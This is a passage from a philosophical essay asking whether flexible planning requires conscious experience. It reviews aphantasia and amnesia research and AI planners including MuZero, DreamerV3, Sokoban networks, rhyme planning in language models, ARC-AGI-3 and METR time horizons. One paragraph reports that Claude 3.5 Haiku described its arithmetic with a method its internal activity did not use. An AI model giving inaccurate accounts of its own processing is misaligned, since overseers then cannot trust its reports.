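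### Working out moves in the head

Pounder, Jacob and colleagues (2022), in *Only minimal differences between individuals with congenital aphantasia and those with typical imagery*, tested 20 people with lifelong aphantasia and 20 typical imagers of similar age and estimated intelligence. In one of the tests, a planning puzzle, a screen showed two arrangements of three coloured balls in stockings, and participants had to work out the smallest number of moves that would turn one into the other. They couldn't move the balls or use their hands to help, so each intermediate arrangement was a possible state they never saw.

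The groups did not differ detectably in accuracy, even on six-move puzzles. The aphantasic group seemed slower on puzzles with five or six moves, though the difference at each level fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and some aphantasic participants were much slower than others. Imagery may therefore enhance this kind of planning, in Shepherd and Bayne's sense, by making it quicker. Imagery doesn't seem necessary, although groups of 20 are too small to rule out a modest difference in accuracy.

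Pounder and colleagues also asked participants whether two figures built from cubes were the same shape at different angles. Accuracy was again similar. The 17 people with the lowest possible imagery score took longer than the typical imagers, but this result came from an extra analysis that Pounder and colleagues treat cautiously. Both groups took longer when the angle was larger, as if they were turning something in their heads. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes a man known as MX who did the task differently after suddenly losing his imagery. He was as accurate as other people, but his response times hardly depended on the angle between 40 degrees and nearly 180. He said he compared the angles between the objects.

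Aphantasic people also do well at remembering what they have just seen. Keogh, Wicken and Pearson (2021), in *Visual working memory in aphantasia*, found no difference between them and other people in visual or spatial working memory capacity. But aphantasic people reported using different strategies, and they didn't remember horizontal and vertical lines better than slanted ones, as people usually do. That usual advantage may come from using the visual system to store the lines. *Memory without imagery* (2022) reports that aphantasic people did not differ significantly from others even on a task designed to prevent non-visual strategies.

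A person with typical mental imagery who pictures the balls moving may assume that she gets the answer from the image. These results suggest that she may be committing Michel's Consciousness-Only fallacy.

### Unconscious images or something else

People with aphantasia might solve these problems with images they aren't conscious of. In *Unconscious mental imagery*, Nanay (2020) argues that imagery doesn't have to be conscious and that at least some aphantasic people have the unconscious kind. Michel, Morales, Block, Lau and colleagues think this is clearly the best explanation (*Aphantasia as imagery blindsight*). On their view, aphantasic people can use visual information to reason and decide without experiencing it, which they call "blank access". If they are right, a person can plan with the same kind of representation that others experience as a picture, without having that experience.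 That would come close to refuting premise 3. It would also be a problem for Kanai and colleagues, who associate consciousness with generating sensory representations of absent things.

Part of their evidence comes from brain scans like those in Michel's example of remembering the angle of a line. In *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*, Weber, Christophel and colleagues (2024) compared 20 strong and 20 weak imagers. They could reconstruct the remembered angle from activity in the early visual cortex about equally well in both groups. But most of the weak imagers had some imagery, and only five scored below the usual cut-off for aphantasia. The reconstruction worked for those five, but five people provide little evidence about whether aphantasic people rely on this activity.

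Unconscious images should also have effects. When typical imagers imagine something threatening, they tend to sweat slightly, but several studies have found no such response in people with aphantasia. The philosopher Andrea Blomkvist took such findings as a challenge to the unconscious imagery view. Michel and colleagues reply that the participants may not have produced any images, because a task can feel impossible if you aren't aware that you can do it. This is a fair point about the experiments, but it makes it hard to tell an unconscious image from no image. The findings also vary. Mckilliam and Kirberg (2025), in *Aphantasia and the unconscious imagery hypothesis*, note that a surprising number of aphantasic people show priming, in which trying to imagine something affects what they see afterwards.

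More recent evidence suggests that whatever aphantasic people use differs from an ordinary image. In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scanned people's brains while they looked at striped patterns and while they tried to imagine them. Blomkvist explains in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?* that a computer program could tell which pattern the 16 aphantasic participants were trying to imagine. But a program trained on activity from seeing the patterns could recognise the imagined ones only in typical imagers.

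In *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) conclude that this activity shouldn't count as unconscious imagery because it doesn't resemble perception. Blomkvist points out that it must differ from perception in either content or format, and that either difference makes it less able to explain why aphantasic people do well on tasks that seem to need images. She doesn't think one study settles the matter. The early visual cortex may also be the wrong place to look for imagery, since Monzel and colleagues mention patients with damage to the primary visual cortex who can still form mental images.

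In *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia* (2025), Phillips suggests that aphantasic people may keep a schematic kind of spatial imagery, which the usual questionnaire detects poorly. Someone could then be aware of where each ball would go without picturing its colour. Consistent with this, Weber's weak and strong imagers rated their spatial imagery about equally. If Phillips is right, Pounder's participants may have experienced the moves they considered, in a form too abstract for them to call a picture. That would help defenders of premise 3. Researchers could test his explanation by giving the same puzzles to people who report neither visual nor spatial imagery.

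The psychologists Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman compare the mind to a video game, in which one part of the software works out how objects move and another draws them. They suggest that only the drawing is missing in aphantasia. For the ball puzzle, a planner would need only the first part. In *Rendering aphantasia into the social realm*, Zeman, Digard and colleagues (2026) find the comparison illuminating but doubt that the drawing is useless. They propose that its main benefit is social, because it helps people recollect and share their experiences.

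### A sense of oneself in time

Many people with aphantasia know what has happened to them but can hardly relive it. In *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, aphantasic participants also reported being almost totally unable to imagine future events in sensory detail. Michel and colleagues suspect that aphantasic people have more of this sensory information than they report, just as people with blindsight deny seeing things that they can often identify when an experimenter makes them choose an answer.

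Tulving thought that reliving was central to foresight. He distinguished semantic memory, knowledge of facts, from episodic memory, in which a person consciously re-experiences an event from her past. Episodic memory depends on what he called autonoetic consciousness, an awareness of oneself as existing through time, which he thought also lets people project themselves into the future. The driver may know as a fact that the car park will be full, but to foresee the afternoon in Tulving's sense she has to feel that she herself would be sitting in the queue.

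Tulving's main evidence was a patient called K.C., who had extensive brain damage from a traffic accident, including to the hippocampus on both sides. As *Eliminating episodic memory?* recounts, Tulving reported in 1985 that K.C. could neither recollect anything that had happened to him nor imagine what might happen next. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* describes a similar case, the amnesic patient H.M., who answered "whatever is beneficial" when asked what he would do tomorrow.

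In 2007 Demis Hassabis and his co-workers asked patients with hippocampal damage to imagine new scenes, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay. According to *From memory to prospection*, some patients could imagine only the sky, while other people described the beach in rich detail. *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* explains that the patients' main difficulty was fitting the parts of a scene together in space.

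These failures don't show that foresight requires experience. A patient who can imagine only the sky may have no representation of the rest of the beach, conscious or unconscious. The damage could have removed the information along with the experience. Block found the same problem in Searle's argument about epileptic drivers.

Amnesia does not always remove the ability to imagine the future. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) describes two amnesic patients, P01 and Jon, who could imagine new scenes although each had lost half the volume of his hippocampi. Both still had some working hippocampal tissue, which may explain this ability.

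Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, reject the idea that people like K.C. live in a permanent present. Vice's *Philosophy refutes the stuck in time hypothesis of short term memory loss* reports that K.C. could pass up a smaller reward now for a larger one later. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes experiments in which people with hippocampal amnesia valued delayed rewards about as much as healthy people did, even though they couldn't imagine future events in detail. Prompting participants to imagine spending the money made healthy people more willing to wait, but not the amnesic patients. People can therefore weigh future rewards without imagining the future, although imagining it apparently changes how they weigh them.

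Some evidence supports the other side. *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that in Alzheimer's disease and milder cognitive impairment, people who are worse at imagining the future also give less weight to later rewards. But these conditions affect many abilities at once, so poor imagination may not be the cause.

Choosing between two sums of money also takes much less planning than finding a way round a closed road. The experimenter supplies both options, and the patient can rely on the general knowledge that more money is better and that a month isn't very long. *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) used a task somewhat closer to planning, in which amnesic patients described how events could have gone differently. The patients did about as well as other people at taking an event apart, adding new elements and changing the order in which things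 happened. They could evidently represent possibilities and combine them in new ways. But the task did not require them to recollect their own lives or decide what to do next, and patients with severe amnesia do seem to have trouble planning their personal futures.

### Thinking without pictures

A defender of premise 3 can accept all these findings. Nobody has shown that K.C. chose the larger reward without consciously thinking about it, or that Pounder's aphantasic participants solved the puzzles without conscious thoughts such as "the red ball has to move first". Bartolomeo and Arcangeli (2026), in *Congenital aphantasia is not imagery blindsight*, make a similar point against Michel and colleagues. People with blindsight often feel they are guessing, whereas people with aphantasia often say they "just know" the answer. For example, they know that spinach is darker than lettuce and are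 aware that they know it.

Whether this amounts to experience depends on a dispute about cognitive phenomenology. Those who believe in it hold that there is something it is like to think a thought, beyond any images, inner speech or feelings that come with it. The philosopher Galen Strawson gave the example of two people listening to the news in French, only one of whom understands the language. The same sounds reach them both, but their experiences seem to differ, and Strawson took the difference to be an experience of understanding. Sceptics reply that sensory differences are enough to explain the contrast, because the listener who understands French hears separate words instead of a continuous stream, and also has images and feelings that understanding brings.

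Some people with aphantasia also report no inner voice and no imagined touch. If one of them silently plans a detour, she may have no sensory experience of the roads she rejects. A believer in cognitive phenomenology can say that she still experiences her thoughts about them. A sceptic has to say either that she has failed to notice some feeling or faint image, or that she thinks about the rejected roads without any experience of them, in which case premise 3 is false. If she says she "just knows" the other road is worse, that fits either view.

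The defender's reply makes the thesis much harder to test. If the thesis required planners to picture outcomes, a questionnaire and a few puzzles could provide evidence against it. If it only requires them to experience some thought about each outcome, an experimenter must find a planner who takes a possible state into account without consciously thinking of it. Researchers can also check reports of imagery against priming or pupil changes, but it is hard to think of a test for experienced thought that wouldn't equally detect the thinker's ability to report the thought and reason from it. If a defender counts every reportable thought as an experience, premise 3 becomes nearly as trivial as it is when "conscious" means access-conscious.

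Introspection has failed to settle such questions before. In the early twentieth century, Marbe and his colleagues in Würzburg reported having thoughts without images. Edward Titchener's observers at Cornell looked for such thoughts and found faint images and sensations instead. Neither group could show that the other's introspection was faulty.

Aphantasia is strong evidence against the claim that people must form detailed pictures of the outcomes they compare, even if Phillips is right about spatial imagery. The amnesia studies count against Tulving's more demanding requirement when people choose between rewards that someone else has described, though a felt sense of one's own future may still matter for deciding unprompted what to do next year. But neither people with aphantasia nor people with amnesia provide a clear case of planning without any conscious thought of the possible outcomes.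 The claim that people need such thoughts is therefore still open, but its defenders must also show that thinking about an outcome is itself an experience before they can conclude premise 3.

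## Artificial planners as test cases

Whenever a person plans, they might have a fleeting conscious thought that nobody notices. Few people suspect this of a satellite navigation unit. If any machine plans flexibly without experiencing anything, premise 3 is false as a claim about every possible planner. Whether a machine's planning counts as a counterexample depends partly on how the machine works.

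### Searching with known rules

In the simplest planners, programmers supply the rules. A navigation unit stores a list of junctions, the roads between them and the time each road takes. To find a route, it works outwards from the car, always extending the quickest route it has found so far. When the quickest route so far ends at the destination, no other route can be quicker. If a road closes, the unit deletes that road and repeats the calculation. It can plan routes between pairs of places that no programmer thought about.

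Chess has too many positions to search completely, so a chess program looks a limited number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and assumes that each player will choose their own best move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, point out that programs that look ahead have beaten world champions at several games and planned deliveries and chemical syntheses. But someone has to give them the rules or an accurate simulator.

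These programs represent possible states about as explicitly as anything could. An engineer can stop one and print the routes it has rejected, with the reason for each.

### Learning a model

Schrittwieser and colleagues built a program called MuZero that learns its own model, so it doesn't need the rules. It uses three functions:

s = h(o)

(r, s′) = g(s, a)

(p, v) = f(s)

MuZero's function h turns observations, o, into a list of numbers called a hidden state, s. The function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, a, and predicts the immediate reward, r, and the next hidden state, s′. The function f estimates which actions are promising, p, and how much reward to expect in the long run, v. MuZero can apply g repeatedly to predict the results of a sequence of actions it hasn't taken. In board games it runs 800 simulations before each move, spending most of them on actions that look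 good so far. It then favours the action it tried most often in the simulations. MuZero played Go, chess and shogi as well as AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules.

MuZero learns to predict only rewards, values and good actions, so its hidden states need not contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

MuZero also played many Atari video games well with a single simulation per move, which amounts to taking the action that f recommends. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search during training. If so, much of its skill at these games had become something like habit.

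*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, a program that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to simulate sequences of up to 16 steps. A separate network learns to choose actions entirely from these sequences. When DreamerV3 acts, that network chooses "without lookahead planning". Collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft takes a long series of preparatory steps, and DreamerV3 was the first program to do it without human examples. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes a successor, Dreamer 4, that did its reinforcement learning entirely inside its model. Both resemble an animal that uses replay to learn from simulated experience and then acts on what it has learned. Farsighted behaviour therefore doesn't prove that a system is looking ahead when it acts.

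A more recent robot does look ahead as it acts. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) combines a network that handles images and text with one that predicts video. The first network proposes a movement, and the second predicts what the robot's cameras would show if the arm made it. The first network inspects the predicted video and corrects the plan, for example by raising the gripper if a can is about to hit the rim of a basket. Finally, the system predicts the results of small variations of the movement and picks the best one. Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with a planner that lacked only the predicted video.

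| Test | Success without predicted video | Success with predicted video |
|---|---|---|
| Two familiar tasks in a row (simulated robot) | 42% | 72% |
| Familiar tasks with objects in new places (simulated robot) | 38% | 82% |
| New tasks (simulated robot) | 40% | 78% |
| New tasks (real robot, 40 trials) | 10% | 65% |

Before the trials with the real robot, Zhang and colleagues gave the video network ten failed attempts to put a can in the basket, so it couldn't copy a successful attempt at the task. The robot produces detailed sensory representations of events that haven't happened, and these representations improve its choices. Under the strong version of Kanai and colleagues' theory, the robot should therefore be conscious.

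### Plans that nobody programmed

Some networks learn to plan without being given a model or a search procedure. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player must push every box on a grid onto a target, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and his co-workers trained a network to play Sokoban by rewarding success. The network did better when it had extra computing time before it moved, and a 2024 study by Taufeeque and co-workers found the same. This looks like planning, but a large collection of rules of thumb might behave in much the same way.

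Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore examined the internal activity of a network of this type. They trained simple programs called probes to predict from this activity, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and some of them changed when the first route turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps, the paths predicted its later actions more accurately.

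Recordings from rats don't show whether the animals use the paths their brains represent. Bush and colleagues tested this in their network by editing its activity. They designed 200 levels with a short path and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They then added the pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short path, along with a pattern pointing towards the long path. After these edits, the network completed the level by the long path 90 to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they edited. Random patterns of similar strength produced this result only about 30% of the time. Edits to the planned routes of boxes worked in 56 to 81% of cases, still much more often than random ones.

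Language models, which generate text a word or so at a time, could in principle write rhyming poems by improvising each line and finding a rhyme at the end. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans the rhyme before it starts the line. Given a line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Patterns of activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" had appeared before it wrote the first word of that second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead.

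Lindsey and colleagues also inserted the pattern for "rabbit" or "green" while the model was writing couplets from a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the line ended with the inserted word, and the earlier words often changed to suit it. For example, a second line about a peaceful night became one about a green meadow. This is good evidence that the model used the planned word to write the line. However, they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or their method may have missed the plans.

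Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a similar standard for planning in language models. A representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word and shape the words that lead up to it. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model met this standard in simple sentences. For example, its representation of "accountant" made it write "an" instead of "a" beforehand. In couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom used it to shape the line. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports evidence of both effects across 23 models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also distinguishes between information about a rhyme that researchers can read from a model's activity and information that the model uses.

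### Long and unfamiliar tasks

AI agents now handle problems much less familiar than planning a line of a poem. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a test made up of new games without instructions. The player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, one model using hand-built software scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. One would expect this from a system that depends on prepared responses. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the best score had reached 30.2% by late July.

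OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then raised the record to 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model did this with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. When it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, it scored 62.7%. With the reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it wasn't just trying everything until something worked.

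Astra's notes recorded where objects were, what rules they followed and what sequence of actions to take. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run its own programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to predict where patrols would go, and a third to check its predictions against what happened. Astra was using a model to work out the results of actions in a new game, whatever else was going on inside it.

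Other tests measure the length of the tasks an agent can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the non-profit METR, defines an agent's "time horizon" by how long a human expert would need for a task. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, even if the agent finishes them much faster. In May 2026 METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks.

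METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models do less well where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't find any of the models' designs for new AI tests useful.

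METR's tasks are mostly in computing and may resemble work in the models' training data, so they are better evidence of persistence than of flexibility. The unfamiliar games are stronger evidence of flexibility than METR's tasks are.

### The argument from machines

A critic of premise 3 can now argue that some machines plan flexibly without experiencing the possible states they compare, and that flexible planning therefore doesn't require anyone to experience possible states.

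The argument is valid, but the same machine must both plan flexibly and lack conscious experience. A navigation unit almost certainly experiences nothing, but it plans only routes. Astra plans much more generally, but nobody fully understands how it works, so it is harder to be sure that it has no experience.

The critic doesn't need to be certain that Astra experiences nothing, though. Someone who accepts that Astra plans flexibly and is 90% confident that it has no experiences can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to the claim that flexible planning requires experience in principle. The claim also requires every other flexible planner to have experiences, so its probability may be lower still.

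### Is the planning too narrow?

Defenders of premise 3 may answer that these machines don't plan flexibly enough. This reply is reasonable for a chess program, and it also applies to the Sokoban network, since Bush and colleagues leave open whether an all-purpose network could learn to plan in any environment. It is much less convincing for Astra, because working out the rules and goal of an unknown game is harder than finding a way round a closed road.

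ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A defender could therefore say that only planning in messier situations requires experience. But the driver's detour, which was supposed to be a clear example of flexible planning, isn't very messy either. The defender also has to explain why planning in messy situations would require experience when learning a new game doesn't. A standard for flexible planning that excludes Astra would probably exclude rats and jays as well.

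This reply can be tested if defenders say in advance what a machine would have to do. ARC Prize expected the number of actions needed to keep separating people from AI, and Astra's results proved this wrong. A philosopher who had made the same prediction about unconscious planners would have had to reconsider. But if defenders raise the standard after every success, no machine can refute them. The same is true if they refuse to call anything planning unless it is conscious, because premise 3 is then true by definition.

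### Could the machines be conscious?

Defenders can instead accept that Astra plans and conclude that it has experiences. This inference is legitimate if they have strong independent support for premise 3. But if their only reason for thinking that Astra is conscious is that it plans, they need other evidence of experience, because they could say the same about any planner, including the navigation unit, and no machine could be a counterexample.

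A model's descriptions of its own processing are weak evidence of how it plans. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Its internal activity showed that it had instead estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately. The model had learned to explain addition from human explanations. If it reported picturing a rabbit before writing its poem, that report could also have come from human writing.

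The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long and their co-authors proposed a more systematic approach in 2023 and updated it in 2025. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), they drew 14 indicators from five scientific approaches to consciousness, including workspace theory and attention schema theory. An indicator is a property that would make a system more likely to be conscious, such as a workspace that broadcasts information. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) says the 2023 study found no AI system with more than a few of these indicators. Butlin, Long and their co-authors concluded that no system at the time was conscious, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators. Their 2023 conclusion can't settle whether Astra is conscious, because Astra is a much later system.

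Their approach also assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever hardware performs them. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) describes this view, computational functionalism, as the study's working hypothesis. According to *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), if the view is false, conscious AI will remain at best a theoretical possibility until engineers move beyond current designs. Even if it is true, the indicators don't guarantee consciousness. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that a system could have many of them and still not be conscious, because its operators would maintain, and could replace, its apparent life history.

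The list isn't an independent test of premise 3 either. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes that two of the indicators concern agency, which Butlin and his co-authors define as pursuing goals by interacting with an environment. A machine that plans and acts will therefore score higher partly because it pursues goals. To find out whether planning can occur without consciousness, researchers would have to use only the other indicators.

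Even a high score on the other indicators would not settle premise 3, because the indicators are about whole systems and premise 3 is about particular representations. Astra might experience the state of a game without experiencing the moves it rejected. Fleming and Michel think something similar is true of people, who in their view see the present consciously but simulate the future unconsciously.

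### Does consciousness depend on life?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks a computer's planning gives us very little evidence about whether it is conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he doubts that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He considers conscious AI unlikely on the current path, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. In an interview with Nautilus, he said that consciousness and intelligence are "very different things".

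One reason to think biology may matter to consciousness is that brains don't separate computing from staying alive as neatly as computers separate software from hardware. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, which introduces a conversation with Seth, gives the example of neurons that interact with the body's metabolism. A complete simulation of a brain would have to include that metabolism. This makes a brain harder to copy than a list of its connections suggests, but it doesn't show that metabolism determines whether something has experiences.

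In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner considers Seth's view indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living things. If a machine could have the relevant properties without being alive, Seth's argument would rule out fewer machines than it seems to.

If Seth is right about today's computers, the critic's argument succeeds, because Astra plans flexibly without experiencing anything. Anyone who thinks planning requires experience in principle has to reject his view of these machines. But his view leaves open whether living creatures such as people and rats could plan without experiencing the outcomes they compare.

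Critics can also make their position immune to evidence. Seth does describe changes that would make conscious AI more plausible. But someone who would deny that a machine was conscious whatever it did and however it worked hasn't tested premise 3 any more than someone who calls every planner conscious.

### Only brains like ours

The safest reply for defenders is that premise 3 was only about humans and similar animals, so no machine can refute it. But they then need to say which features of our brains matter.

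One candidate is the risk of confusing simulation with perception, which is central to Fleming and Michel's theory. Zhang's robot predicts images in the same form as those from its cameras, but it doesn't risk confusing them because its program keeps track of which are which.

Researchers could refute that version of the claim by finding a person or an animal whose brain runs the same risk but who plans without conscious experience. If defenders replied that this brain wasn't enough like ours, and had no other reason to exclude it, even evidence about people could no longer refute their claim.
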